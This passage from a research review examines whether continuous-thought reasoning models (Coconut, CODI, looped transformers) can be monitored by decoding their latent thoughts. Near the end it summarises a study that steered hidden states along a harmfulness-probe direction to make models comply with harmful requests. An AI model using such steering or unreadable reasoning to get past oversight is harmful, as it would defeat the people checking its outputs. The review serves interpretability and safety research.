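Joint training may make the model less likely to use its thoughts, because it also teaches the model to answer immediately. On GSM8k, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1% when trained separately but 22.1% when trained jointly, about the same as its direct answers. However, the tests that cut short or replaced the thoughts used separately trained models, and their results agree with the joint results on the logic puzzles. The comparison is less settled on arithmetic. For CODI on Llama 1B, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that thoughts lowered accuracy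 by 2.4 points, while Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the method, found a gain of 4.9.

### Models trained from scratch

The results were different when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. At intermediate thoughts, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its neighbours on wrong paths also had substantial probability. This remained true when the model learned to write out the steps before it learned to use thoughts.

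The drop to 13.8% probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute. Accuracy without thoughts averaged 30.9% over three training runs. That is still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, so the model must often have named some other node. This may be because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the models to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. The model may therefore use the number of thoughts as a cue for how far along the path to answer, and removing the thoughts would remove that cue along with anything else they contained.

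The test also doesn't show that the model needs the alternatives. Removing a thought deletes the leading candidate along with the alternatives, so a model that relied only on the leading candidate would fail too. A stricter test would delete the wrong-path nodes from each thought and keep the leading candidate.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also argue that embedding width limits superposition. They compared models of about 15 million parameters, making them narrower as they added layers. The table shows those results alongside results from their appendix, where the width stayed at 768. All figures are averages over three runs.

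| Layers | Width at 15M parameters | With thoughts | Without | With thoughts, width 768 | Without, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Accuracy falls as the models get narrower and deeper, but it falls about as far when layers are added at a fixed width, so the extra layers could account for the decline. Comparing only two-layer models gives better evidence for the role of width. They scored 64.9% at width 64, 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. In theory, the width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of nodes, which is about 28 in these graphs, but trained models seem to need much more width than the theoretical minimum.

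The same table weakens the argument that pretraining causes the shortcuts. Averaged over three runs, models trained from scratch lose 65 points without their thoughts if they have 2 layers, about 15 with 8 layers and 17 with 12, though the 12-layer runs vary widely. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues based their conclusion that depth doesn't lead to shortcuts on single runs, in which the 12-layer model lost 57 points. GPT-2 also has 12 layers, so its fine-tuned version may skip its thoughts partly because it is deep enough to solve the puzzle without them.

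### Training a model to superpose

None of these experiments covers Latent-SFT, in which Deng and colleagues train a model to reason with explicit mixtures of token embeddings. They cut a written solution into segments of, say, two tokens and compress each segment into one mixture. The mixtures must retain enough information for a model to write the rest of the solution. The model then learns to produce such mixtures itself.

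On Llama 1B, Latent-SFT scored 52.4% on GSM8k in about 13 steps, while written reasoning scored 49.4% in 70 tokens. The same framework scored 41.1% when it used raw hidden states instead of mixtures. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a limit of 4,000 tokens, Latent-SFT with mixtures scored 79.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, against 73.8% for written reasoning. Mixtures are evidently a useful format, but each mixture comes from a single written solution, so the gains could come from compressing one path well.

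To find out whether the mixtures combine several paths, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to the GSM8k test problems. They lined up each solution m with the model's thoughts. For each thought t, they added up the probability it gives to the tokens in the corresponding segment, counting only the thought's top 100 tokens. If this sum is $q_{m,t}$ and there are T thoughts, then apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite,

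$$s_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q_{m,t}, \qquad P_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\Big)$$

The effective number of paths, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is 1 when one solution has all the support and equals the number of solutions when they all have equal support. It averaged roughly 3 to 4, above the 1.7 threshold that Deng and colleagues use as evidence of parallel reasoning.

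This measure can be high even when the model follows only one path, because solutions to the same problem share numbers and symbols. In one problem about selling eggs, a solution could subtract 3 and then 4 from 16, or 4 and then 3, but both end with 9 × 2 = 18. A thought that encodes only this last step supports both solutions.

Averaging over thoughts also hides strong preferences. Suppose a problem has five solutions, the median number that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report for this dataset. If every thought gives one solution's tokens a combined probability of 30% and each other solution's tokens 10%, then $P_m$ is 3/7 for the favourite and 1/7 for each of the rest. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is then 4.4, regardless of the number of thoughts. But if the thoughts were independent pieces of evidence, six of them would together favour that solution over any other by 729 to 1, because each favours it by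 3 to 1.

The averages of 3 to 4 would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the same calculation for a model known to follow one path. Deng and colleagues don't report one, and they don't test whether removing the thoughts or the alternatives changes the answers. The measure is therefore only weak evidence that several paths are present, and it doesn't show whether the model uses them, which is the critics' question. The critics tested other methods, so Latent-SFT may still produce superposition.

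If continuous thoughts held several solutions at once, we might expect training on several solutions per problem to help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI did not improve when trained on additional valid solutions to the same problems.

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for superposition. Its method also trains each thought to match a mixture of tokens, but with weights that record word order. For the step "5+3=8", each token could get half the weight of the one before it, giving about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. If a token appears twice, its total weight still reveals both positions, because no other set of positions has the same total. The paper proves that such thoughts can carry out breadth-first search, with one thought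 per search step. It also reports higher accuracy than other methods on two search benchmarks, which is consistent with parallel search but doesn't establish it. In ordinary MUX training, a thought mixes the successive tokens of one step, so a readout with many tokens doesn't necessarily contain many paths.

### What token readouts would miss

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues defined superposition in terms of tokens, but a model could represent two whole strategies at once, such as working backwards from the total and setting up an equation, along directions that correspond to no particular word. The logit lens would not detect this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves suggest that useful parallel exploration probably happens at the level of strategies. Many of the mixtures they saw in Soft Thinking combined tokens such as "(" and "{", which reflect uncertainty about punctuation.

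*The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) avoids depending on tokens by using a variant of CODI that passes each thought through a square matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions it contains. On ProsQA, rank made no difference to training. But superposed features can lie at small angles to one another, so a matrix could hold several paths without a correspondingly high rank.

Tests that remove or replace thoughts don't have this limitation, because they delete everything the thoughts contain, whatever direction it is encoded in. Their results on the logic puzzles are therefore evidence against the thoughts holding several strategies, as well as against their holding several tokens, at least in Coconut and CODI models fine-tuned from pretrained ones. On arithmetic, the same tests show that the thoughts matter, but not whether they hold one strategy or several.

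## Can intermediate steps be decoded from continuous thoughts?

Coconut and CODI models lose accuracy on grade-school arithmetic when researchers replace their continuous thoughts with averages, so these thoughts contain information the models use. Researchers can usually decode the intermediate results from the thoughts when a solution takes two or three steps, but less often when the solution is longer or the model's answer is wrong. However, all of these models were trained on written solutions, which may be why their thoughts are readable.

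### One problem, thought by thought

For Carmen's puzzles (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70), the logit lens lists that Dilgren and Wiegreffe published for GPT-2 trained with Coconut contain many of the numbers that go into the calculations as well as the three results:

| Hidden state | Top token | Some others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20, 300 |
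| 3 | end-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" |
| 4 | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| 6 | answer marker | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The first six states are the continuous thoughts. The closing marker replaces the seventh state as input, but the model can still attend to the computation that produced it through the cache. The numbers 3 and 10 appear one state before their product, 30, and 5 and 8 appear one state before theirs, 40. The 30 appears again just before the final addition.

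Apart from the stray "plus", the lists don't show which operation connects the numbers, so a reader has to infer the multiplication from 3, 10 and 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators in any of their models' thoughts.

### Searching for a known solution

To find out how common such examples are, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a *backtracking search* that looks for a gold reasoning trace (a known correct solution). It first checks that the final answer is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model writes its answer. It then looks in the thoughts for the numbers used in the last step, then for the numbers that produced those, and so on. Each number must appear before the result it leads to, and the search succeeds only if it finds the whole solution.

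For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the standard solution for 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. This rose to 65% when any known valid solution counted, and to 93% when the search could also take numbers from the question. Under that last rule, the model's thoughts on the Carmen problem need to contain only 30 and 40.

The other three models (Coconut on Llama 1B, and CODI on both base models) reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and 8% to 17% without them. Their thoughts usually contain results but not the numbers used to compute them. In one problem, someone eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, at 4 yogurts for $5. The thoughts of CODI on GPT-2 showed the intermediate results, 60 yogurts and 15 packs, but the search had to take the other numbers from the question. The model can also get those numbers from the question through attention, so there is little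 need to copy them into the thoughts.

Ten tokens from each of several states might match some solutions by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance explains little of the result. A stricter control would use wrong calculations on the right numbers, such as 10 × 8 and 5 × 3 for Carmen, because a thought might contain several products of the numbers in the question.

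For 24% to 36% of wrong answers, the search also found a correct solution in the thoughts, but they encoded a wrong solution more strongly. In one problem, Bailey has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the model must find how much she started with. Coconut on GPT-2 correctly produced 40, but added it to 100 instead of subtracting it, and answered 140. The right answer, 60, ranked sixth. Someone reading these thoughts could see which step went wrong.

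Longer solutions were much harder to find. For correct answers, with numbers from the question allowed, the success rate on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. These drops are larger than the extra steps alone would explain. A two-step solution has one intermediate result to find and a five-step solution has four, so if each of the four were as easy to find as the one, the five-step rates would be about 96% (0.99⁴) for Coconut and 52% (0.85⁴) for CODI.

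Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long chains of reasoning. The training schedule may also contribute, because it gave Coconut on GPT-2 two thoughts for each of the first three written steps and none for any further steps. In one four-step problem about crabs, the standard solution calculates 36, 76, 46 and 122. The thoughts showed 36, 46 and 122, which suggests that the model skipped 76 and added 36, 46 and 40 in one step. The search recorded a failure because no solution on its list added all three numbers at once.

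Other failures came from differences in notation. For example, the standard solution wrote 30% as 30/100, but the thoughts showed only 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as lower bounds, although a few examples aren't enough to tell how many failures have such harmless causes.

### Reconstructing an unknown solution

Someone monitoring a model wouldn't have the correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *forward chaining* method reconstructs a solution from the thoughts and the question. It assumes that the highest-ranked whole number in a thought is the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could produce that number from the question, earlier results or the top ten tokens of a preceding thought, and tests them by editing the question.

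In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and 10 times as many medals exist as the two have together. One thought of CODI on Llama 1B has 17 as its top number, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The edits distinguish them:

| Edit to the question | Expected from 22 − 5 | Expected from 5 + 22 − 10 | Top number in the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
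| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The method then finds 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completes the solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied forward chaining to 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fitted in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, it produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. Requiring only one test is too lenient, since 5 + 22 − 10 would have qualified, but requiring all three may be too strict, because a correctly identified step fails if the model miscalculates on the edited question.

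Verified solutions could be reconstructed much less often when this model's answer was wrong than when it was right, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model makes more mistakes in these cases because it skips steps. Failure to reconstruct a solution could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable.

CODI's rates differed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama 1B, but Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama 1B. Of the four models, Coconut on Llama 1B lost the least accuracy when averages replaced its thoughts, so it may do most of its arithmetic elsewhere, for instance while it processes the question. Its lower rates therefore don't necessarily mean that its thoughts are in a more obscure code.

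### Swapping the decoded numbers

Forward chaining shows that a number in a thought responds correctly to changes in the question, but not that the model uses it. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model does use it in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (2025). They trained CODI on Llama 1B and wrote 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more, so 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth.

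They then replaced one vector at a time with an average over other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate values, accuracy didn't change. When the values differed, accuracy fell notably only for the third and fifth vectors. Even random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower accuracy, so the model seems to need nothing more once it has used the second result.

If the model relies on the fifth vector, changing its value should change the answer predictably. For example, replacing 16 with 20 should give 8 + 20 = 28. Such swaps produced the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, though still not very often. The original numbers remained in the question, so the model could still use them to work out the original answer.

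To rule out that alternative, Cywiński and colleagues averaged the model's activations on each question over 50 versions with different numbers. This preserved the structure of the problem but hid its numbers, and accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting the original thoughts back raised it to about 20%. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values did equally well, while thoughts with different values didn't help. On these problems, the decoded numbers therefore account for most of what the thoughts contribute, but the model normally relies on the question too. Every template had exactly two intermediate results, which made them easier to locate than they would be in ordinary use.

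### Do the thoughts alternate between storing and calculating?

Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Scratchpad Thinking*, describe a regular cycle in CODI, in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered ones calculate with them. Cywiński and colleagues' results fit this cycle if the count starts at zero, so that their third and fifth vectors are thoughts 2 and 4. Odd and even thoughts also differed in informal experiments on their model with a *tuned lens*, which applies a small learned correction for each layer before the output matrix. A lens trained on one set returned mostly numbers, and a lens trained on the other returned more words and line breaks.

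The pattern may not be general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but no clear alternation in CODI on Llama 1B and none in Coconut. Aswal and colleagues also found the pattern in controls with no latent training, which casts doubt on whether latent reasoning produces it.

CODI doesn't always store every step either. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which each step multiplies a running total by a given number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus M:

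$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

Liang and Pan found the intermediate totals in the continuous thoughts when the chain was short. On longer or harder chains, they found only some of the later totals or none.

Liang and Pan attribute this to versions of the task that allow a model to discard information. For example, if M is 10 and the last multiplier is 5, every even total leads to 1 and every odd total to 6, so the model only needs to determine whether the total is even. If the exact total can't be decoded, the model may never have calculated it.

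### What a trained reader can recover

In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network, the Calibrated Latent Reader, to look for patterns that the logit lens can miss. They designed it for latent messages as well as continuous thoughts. The reader is a four-layer transformer that receives the thoughts so far, a question about them and one or more candidate answers, but not the original maths problem.

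A small adapter converts each thought to the width the reader uses. The transformer then processes the thoughts together with the question and the candidates. The candidates can't attend to one another, so the reader compares each of them with the same evidence. A scoring network g then combines three things: the transformer's output for candidate j, written $v_j$, the latest thought $r_t$, and a few numerical features of the candidate, $\nu_j$:

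$$\ell_j = g([v_j;\, r_t;\, \nu_j])$$

When one of several candidates must be right, softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues trained the reader on CODI's thoughts and tested it on 1,005 new problems. One question was which of four numbers the model would give as its final answer, where guessing would score 25%. Another, which they call membership, was whether a given number was a result in the reference solution, where guessing would score 50%.

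| Reader | Final answer, GPT-2 | Membership, GPT-2 | Final answer, Llama 1B | Membership, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts supplied | 35.9% | 49.8% | 39.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear probe | 53.4% | 50.1% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
| Two-layer probe | 58.6% | 68.3% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| Attention probe | 65.4% | 72.0% | 57.8% | 66.6% |
| Calibrated Latent Reader | 76.1% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% |

Whether a thought counts as readable therefore depends on the method used to read it. Someone who tried only the linear probe might conclude that the thoughts contain no information about which numbers belong to the solution, even though other methods can recover much of it.

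The linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is stored in a complicated form, however. If a linear probe receives a thought z and a candidate c together, it can only add a score for one to a score for the other:

$$\text{score}(z, c) = a \cdot z + b \cdot c$$

Half of the candidate numbers for each thought are right. Wang and colleagues drew the wrong ones from other problems' solutions, so any given number is also right about half the time. This means neither the thought nor the number is informative by itself, and a sum of one term for each can't express whether the two match. A probe that uses such a sum and is trained in the usual way can do no better than give every pair a probability of 50%.

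The logit lens can express this, even though it is also linear in the thought, because it compares the thought with a different direction for each token. One of Wang and colleagues' tests also suggests that the comparison matters more than the reader's complexity. When they replaced the scoring network with a dot product, membership accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on GPT-2 and 0.9 on Llama 1B. The transformer before the dot product was still nonlinear, so the test doesn't show that a fully linear reader would do as well.

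A much larger reader did no better than the Calibrated Latent Reader. Wang and colleagues used a method called LatentQA to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the same questions about the GPT-2 thoughts. It scored 76.8% on final answers and 76.3% on membership, while using 437 to 648 times as much computation per query. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the thoughts don't contain the information. The scores average over all the thoughts, including early ones produced before the model has worked out the later results. CODI on GPT-2 also solved only about 42% of the test problems, so it may never have calculated some of the numbers in the reference solutions.

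The reader is "calibrated" in that it can return a set of answers with a known error rate. To get sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, Wang and colleagues record how much probability the reader gives to the right answer on a held-out set of problems, then choose a cutoff that would have kept the right answer in about 90% of those problems. The 90% guarantee holds only if new problems resemble the held-out ones. On GPT-2, the sets for the final answer contained the right answer 91.6% of the time and averaged 1.49 options out of four, compared with 2.16 for the two-layer probe.

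The reader also predicted fairly well which problems the model would get right, but it was poor at predicting which of several slightly altered continuations of the same problem would succeed. Its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the continuations' actual success rates. It may therefore detect whether the model tends to solve a problem, but not whether the reasoning is going well.

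### Does readability depend on training with written steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe, like Cywiński and colleagues, warn that the thoughts may be readable because the models also learned to write out their steps. Both groups expect tools such as the logit lens to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining or through reinforcement learning alone.

Cywiński and colleagues' results hint that the written steps do shape the thoughts. CODI's training solutions leave out the final step, and the logit lens didn't show the final answer in its thoughts. Coconut trains on complete solutions, and Carmen's 70 appears in the last latent state. But Wang and colleagues' reader could often pick out CODI's final answer from its thoughts. Either the thoughts contain the answer in a form that the logit lens misses, or the reader infers it from the intermediate results.

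Looped transformers offer a comparison because they can learn to repeat their layers without anyone matching the repetitions to written steps. Huginn, one of the most studied, has 3.5 billion parameters and consists of two opening layers, four repeated layers, and two closing layers called the *coda*.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If it worked step by step, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. Instead, on 67 problems that it answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both quickly became more prominent in the first few repetitions, with the final answer ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result briefly moved ahead around the sixth repetition, which Lu and colleagues do not explain.

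The decoded tokens also depended heavily on the decoding method. After the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". When Lu and colleagues passed the same state through the coda before decoding it, they got 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave numbers, while decoding through the coda gave words such as "answer".

This is weak evidence that latent reasoning is unreadable, because Huginn may not have been doing much of it. It got only 19% of these simple problems right, and on GSM8k it never scored above 5% without written steps, however many repetitions it used. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, used the coda in the same way and found that Huginn's answers did improve. For 732 + 359 = 1091, the top candidate for one token changed from a wrong 0 to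 the correct 9 at the 23rd repetition, but this corrected the answer rather than revealing an intermediate step.

Many looped models may have few intermediate steps to decode, at least among their top-ranked tokens. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had already settled after the first repetition. Huginn was the only model whose tokens settled gradually.

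Smaller models trained without any human language allow a more direct test. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts and asked it questions that required chaining up to ten of them. Longer chains took more repetitions of the loop, so the model seemed to be working through something. But the intermediate entities could never be recovered through the output matrix, as we would expect given the warning about written steps.

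Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, got a different result on a similar task. They trained two kinds of small looped transformer on final answers alone. In one, the logit lens showed the correct intermediate entity at the answer position after every repetition, even for chains longer than any in training. When they inserted the state from another problem, the model usually applied the next relation to that problem's entity. The other kind stored each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so checking only the answer position would have missed them. On tasks that allowed shortcuts, both kinds could reach correct answers even when many intermediate values were barely readable or missing.

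Intermediate states can therefore be readable without written steps. But Liang and colleagues' task was unusually favourable because every intermediate entity could also be a final answer, so the model had already learned to express it through the output matrix. The same is true of 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem, but not of a plan or a reason that takes a whole sentence to state. Lam-Muir's model shows that even this advantage doesn't guarantee readability. None of these studies trained the same model on the same arithmetic problems with and without written steps, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of those steps.

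## Does a decodable pattern show what the model is computing?

Researchers can often decode intermediate results from continuous thoughts, along with probabilities that look like a search. Neither finding shows that the model uses what they decode, or that feeding hidden states back into the model produced the pattern. Aswal and colleagues trained control models, and those without any feedback showed much the same patterns.

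### Taking out the loop

A *matched control* is a model trained in the same way as another, but without the mechanism under test. The main control here is a pause-token model, which lacks Coconut's loop. It goes through the same curriculum, in which thoughts gradually replace the written steps. But at each thought position it receives a learned vector that is the same for every problem, instead of its own previous hidden state. It can still compute at these positions, because each one passes through all the layers and can attend to the question.

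A second control is a version of Coconut that keeps the loop but disrupts the curriculum. Each training step has a 30% chance of using a stage other than the current one. Aswal and colleagues also applied their readouts to a GPT-2 that hadn't been trained on the task and to one trained on written steps. They trained separate models for ProsQA's logic puzzles and GSM8k's word problems, then repeated the experiments with Llama 1B.

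On ProsQA, they stopped each model after a set number of thoughts, made it begin a sentence with "Every", and recorded the probability it gave each category at the matching distance from the start. Hao and colleagues had interpreted a narrowing spread of probability as breadth-first search. The table shows that spread as entropy, from 0 (one category has all the probability) to 1 (an even split), and how often the most probable category was a correct one. All figures are for GPT-2.

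| Thoughts | Coconut | Pause tokens | Disturbed curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47, 65% correct | 0.51, 65% correct | 0.46, 91% correct |
| 2 | 0.48, 63% correct | 0.48, 72% correct | 0.32, 89% correct |
| 3 | 0.26, 85% correct | 0.23, 89% correct | 0.37, 87% correct |
| 4 | 0.14, 93% correct | 0.13, 97% correct | 0.38, 71% correct |

The pause-token model narrows its candidates at least as sharply as Coconut does, so Coconut's feedback loop can't be the reason for the pattern. The model trained with the disturbed curriculum also has the loop and solves 96% of the puzzles, yet its leading candidate gets worse with more thoughts.

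The spread of probability after the first thought is also weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. At that point, the total probability Coconut gives to the candidates rounds to zero, and the entropy describes only how that tiny total is divided among them.

### Readable numbers and right answers

On arithmetic problems, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens at each thought position and counted how often it decoded an intermediate result from the known solution. The decoding rates below average over all positions.

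| Model | Decoded, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Decoded, Llama 1B | Accuracy, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Disturbed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

Among the four GPT-2 models that use thoughts, the pause-token model has the most readable thoughts and the lowest accuracy. Among the four Llama models that use thoughts, the one with the disturbed curriculum has by far the least readable thoughts and the highest accuracy. A Llama model not trained on the task yields intermediate results about as often as CODI does, though it rarely solves the problems.

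The averages exaggerate the pause-token model's lead over CODI. On GPT-2, CODI's decoding rate is between 70% and 75% at every other position and at most 0.5% at the positions in between. The pause-token model's rate never exceeds 66%, but its average is higher because numbers can be decoded from it at every position.

This control rules out the loop as the source of the readable numbers, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use them. Coconut's curriculum rewards any thought position that helps predict the remaining steps, and an intermediate result helps with or without a loop. The pause-token model may well calculate 30 at one of its extra positions and use it later.

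### What happens without the thoughts

To find out whether the models need their thoughts, Aswal and colleagues removed them all at test time:

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Disturbed curriculum | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
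| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI do as well without their latent thoughts, as other groups also found. On arithmetic, both do much worse without them, but the size of Coconut's drop overstates how much its thoughts contribute. Coconut scores 7.7% without them, well below the 19.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. By the end of its training curriculum, Coconut always has latent thoughts, so removing them also puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for.

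On GPT-2, removing the latent thoughts raises the score of the model with the disturbed curriculum by 8.3 points to 39.1%, probably because the model starts writing out its steps instead. Coconut's curriculum begins with complete written solutions, and this model kept training on these throughout. Its score is also close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written steps. If this explanation is right, the test compares reasoning in vectors with reasoning in text, and text works better for this model. On Llama, however, removing the thoughts lowers the disturbed-curriculum model's score by 2.4 points.

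### How much influence, and where?

A model that gets by without its thoughts may still be influenced by them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues measured this with their three-run patching score, the *indirect effect*, which is 1 when a patch fully restores the clean answer and 0 when it restores nothing. Each divergence in the score is an average over the tokens of the answer:

$$\overline{\text{KL}}_{\bullet} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W} \text{KL}\big(P^{(j)}_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P^{(j)}_{\bullet}\big)$$

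Here $P^{(j)}$ is a run's probability distribution over the j-th output token, and the dot stands for either the patched or the corrupted run. W contains only the answer's tokens, excluding fixed wording such as "The answer is:".

The average divergences reported for GPT-2 imply the following effects at the best layer. On the puzzles, restoring Coconut's view of the question has an effect of 0.90, while restoring all its thoughts has an effect of less than 0.1. On arithmetic, the effect is 0.69 for the thoughts and 0.52 for the question, so the thoughts can largely override a question that calls for a different answer. For CODI, the question has a somewhat larger effect than the thoughts (0.60 against 0.48). The thoughts have less effect on Llama, at 0.20 for Coconut and 0.29 for CODI.

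The effect also varies between single thoughts. In Coconut on GPT-2, changing any one of the first three thoughts has an effect of about 0.4 on arithmetic, while changing the sixth has an effect of only 0.07, probably because a change to an early thought passes through the loop into all the later ones.

To locate this influence within a thought, Aswal and colleagues calculated how the model's error would change if they moved the thought slightly in each direction. They did this for every test problem and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the total sensitivity. Writing B for a matrix whose columns are these directions, they split a thought h into the part inside them and the rest, and rescaled only the first part:

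$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting α to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and an α above 1 amplifies it. The control scales an equal number of random directions in the same way.

Deleting the sensitive part cut Coconut's arithmetic accuracy on GPT-2 from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. The same deletion of the sensitive part lowered CODI's accuracy by only 6.1 points. The sensitive part averages 127 of 768 dimensions for Coconut and 36 for CODI, so the influence lies in a minority of directions, though not always in just a few.

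On the puzzles, the sensitive part of a Coconut thought has only about 12 dimensions, and deleting it had no effect. Amplifying it 100 times changed 34.4% of the answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The random push was larger, because 12 random directions out of 768 would capture about 12.5% of a thought's length, while the sensitive part makes up only about 2.6%. The model therefore responds to specific directions in these thoughts, even though it doesn't need them.

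Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's thoughts can influence it to varying degrees, and that asking whether it "uses" them is too crude. This is convincing for arithmetic, where ordinary thoughts change the answer. The puzzle result is weaker evidence because it depends on amplifying one component of a thought 100 times, and the model never produces such a thought itself. The result shows that an amplified thought could steer the model, but not that ordinary thoughts do.

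A reader can also know the sensitive directions without knowing what they mean. Influential thoughts are hard to recognise by how they change from step to step. On GPT-2, thoughts barely changed on the puzzles, where they had little influence, and changed more on arithmetic. On Llama, Coconut's thoughts were nearly static on arithmetic too, but removing them lowered the score by 21 points.

### Placeholders or causal hubs?

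Two studies of larger models reached opposite conclusions, although their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes Coconut's thoughts as placeholders. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the early thoughts as "causal hubs" that can steer the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut, then replaced the continuous thoughts for each question with those from another question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Accuracy barely changed in three models and fell by 3.4 points in the fourth. When they swapped written steps instead, 53% to 75% of the answers changed and accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points.

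They also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. They used a probe to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then moved the hidden states just far enough along it for the probe to classify the request as harmless. In Llama 3 8B, this worked for 50% of requests when they changed the written steps, but for only 5% when they changed the thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were similar, at 11.9% for the written steps and 9.6% for the thoughts.

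These models learned to use continuous thoughts on PrOntoQA, which Coconut can solve without them, so training gave little incentive to encode anything useful in the thoughts. The models were then tested on exam questions and harmful requests. The comparison with written steps is also uneven, because steps copied from another question may state that question's answer outright.

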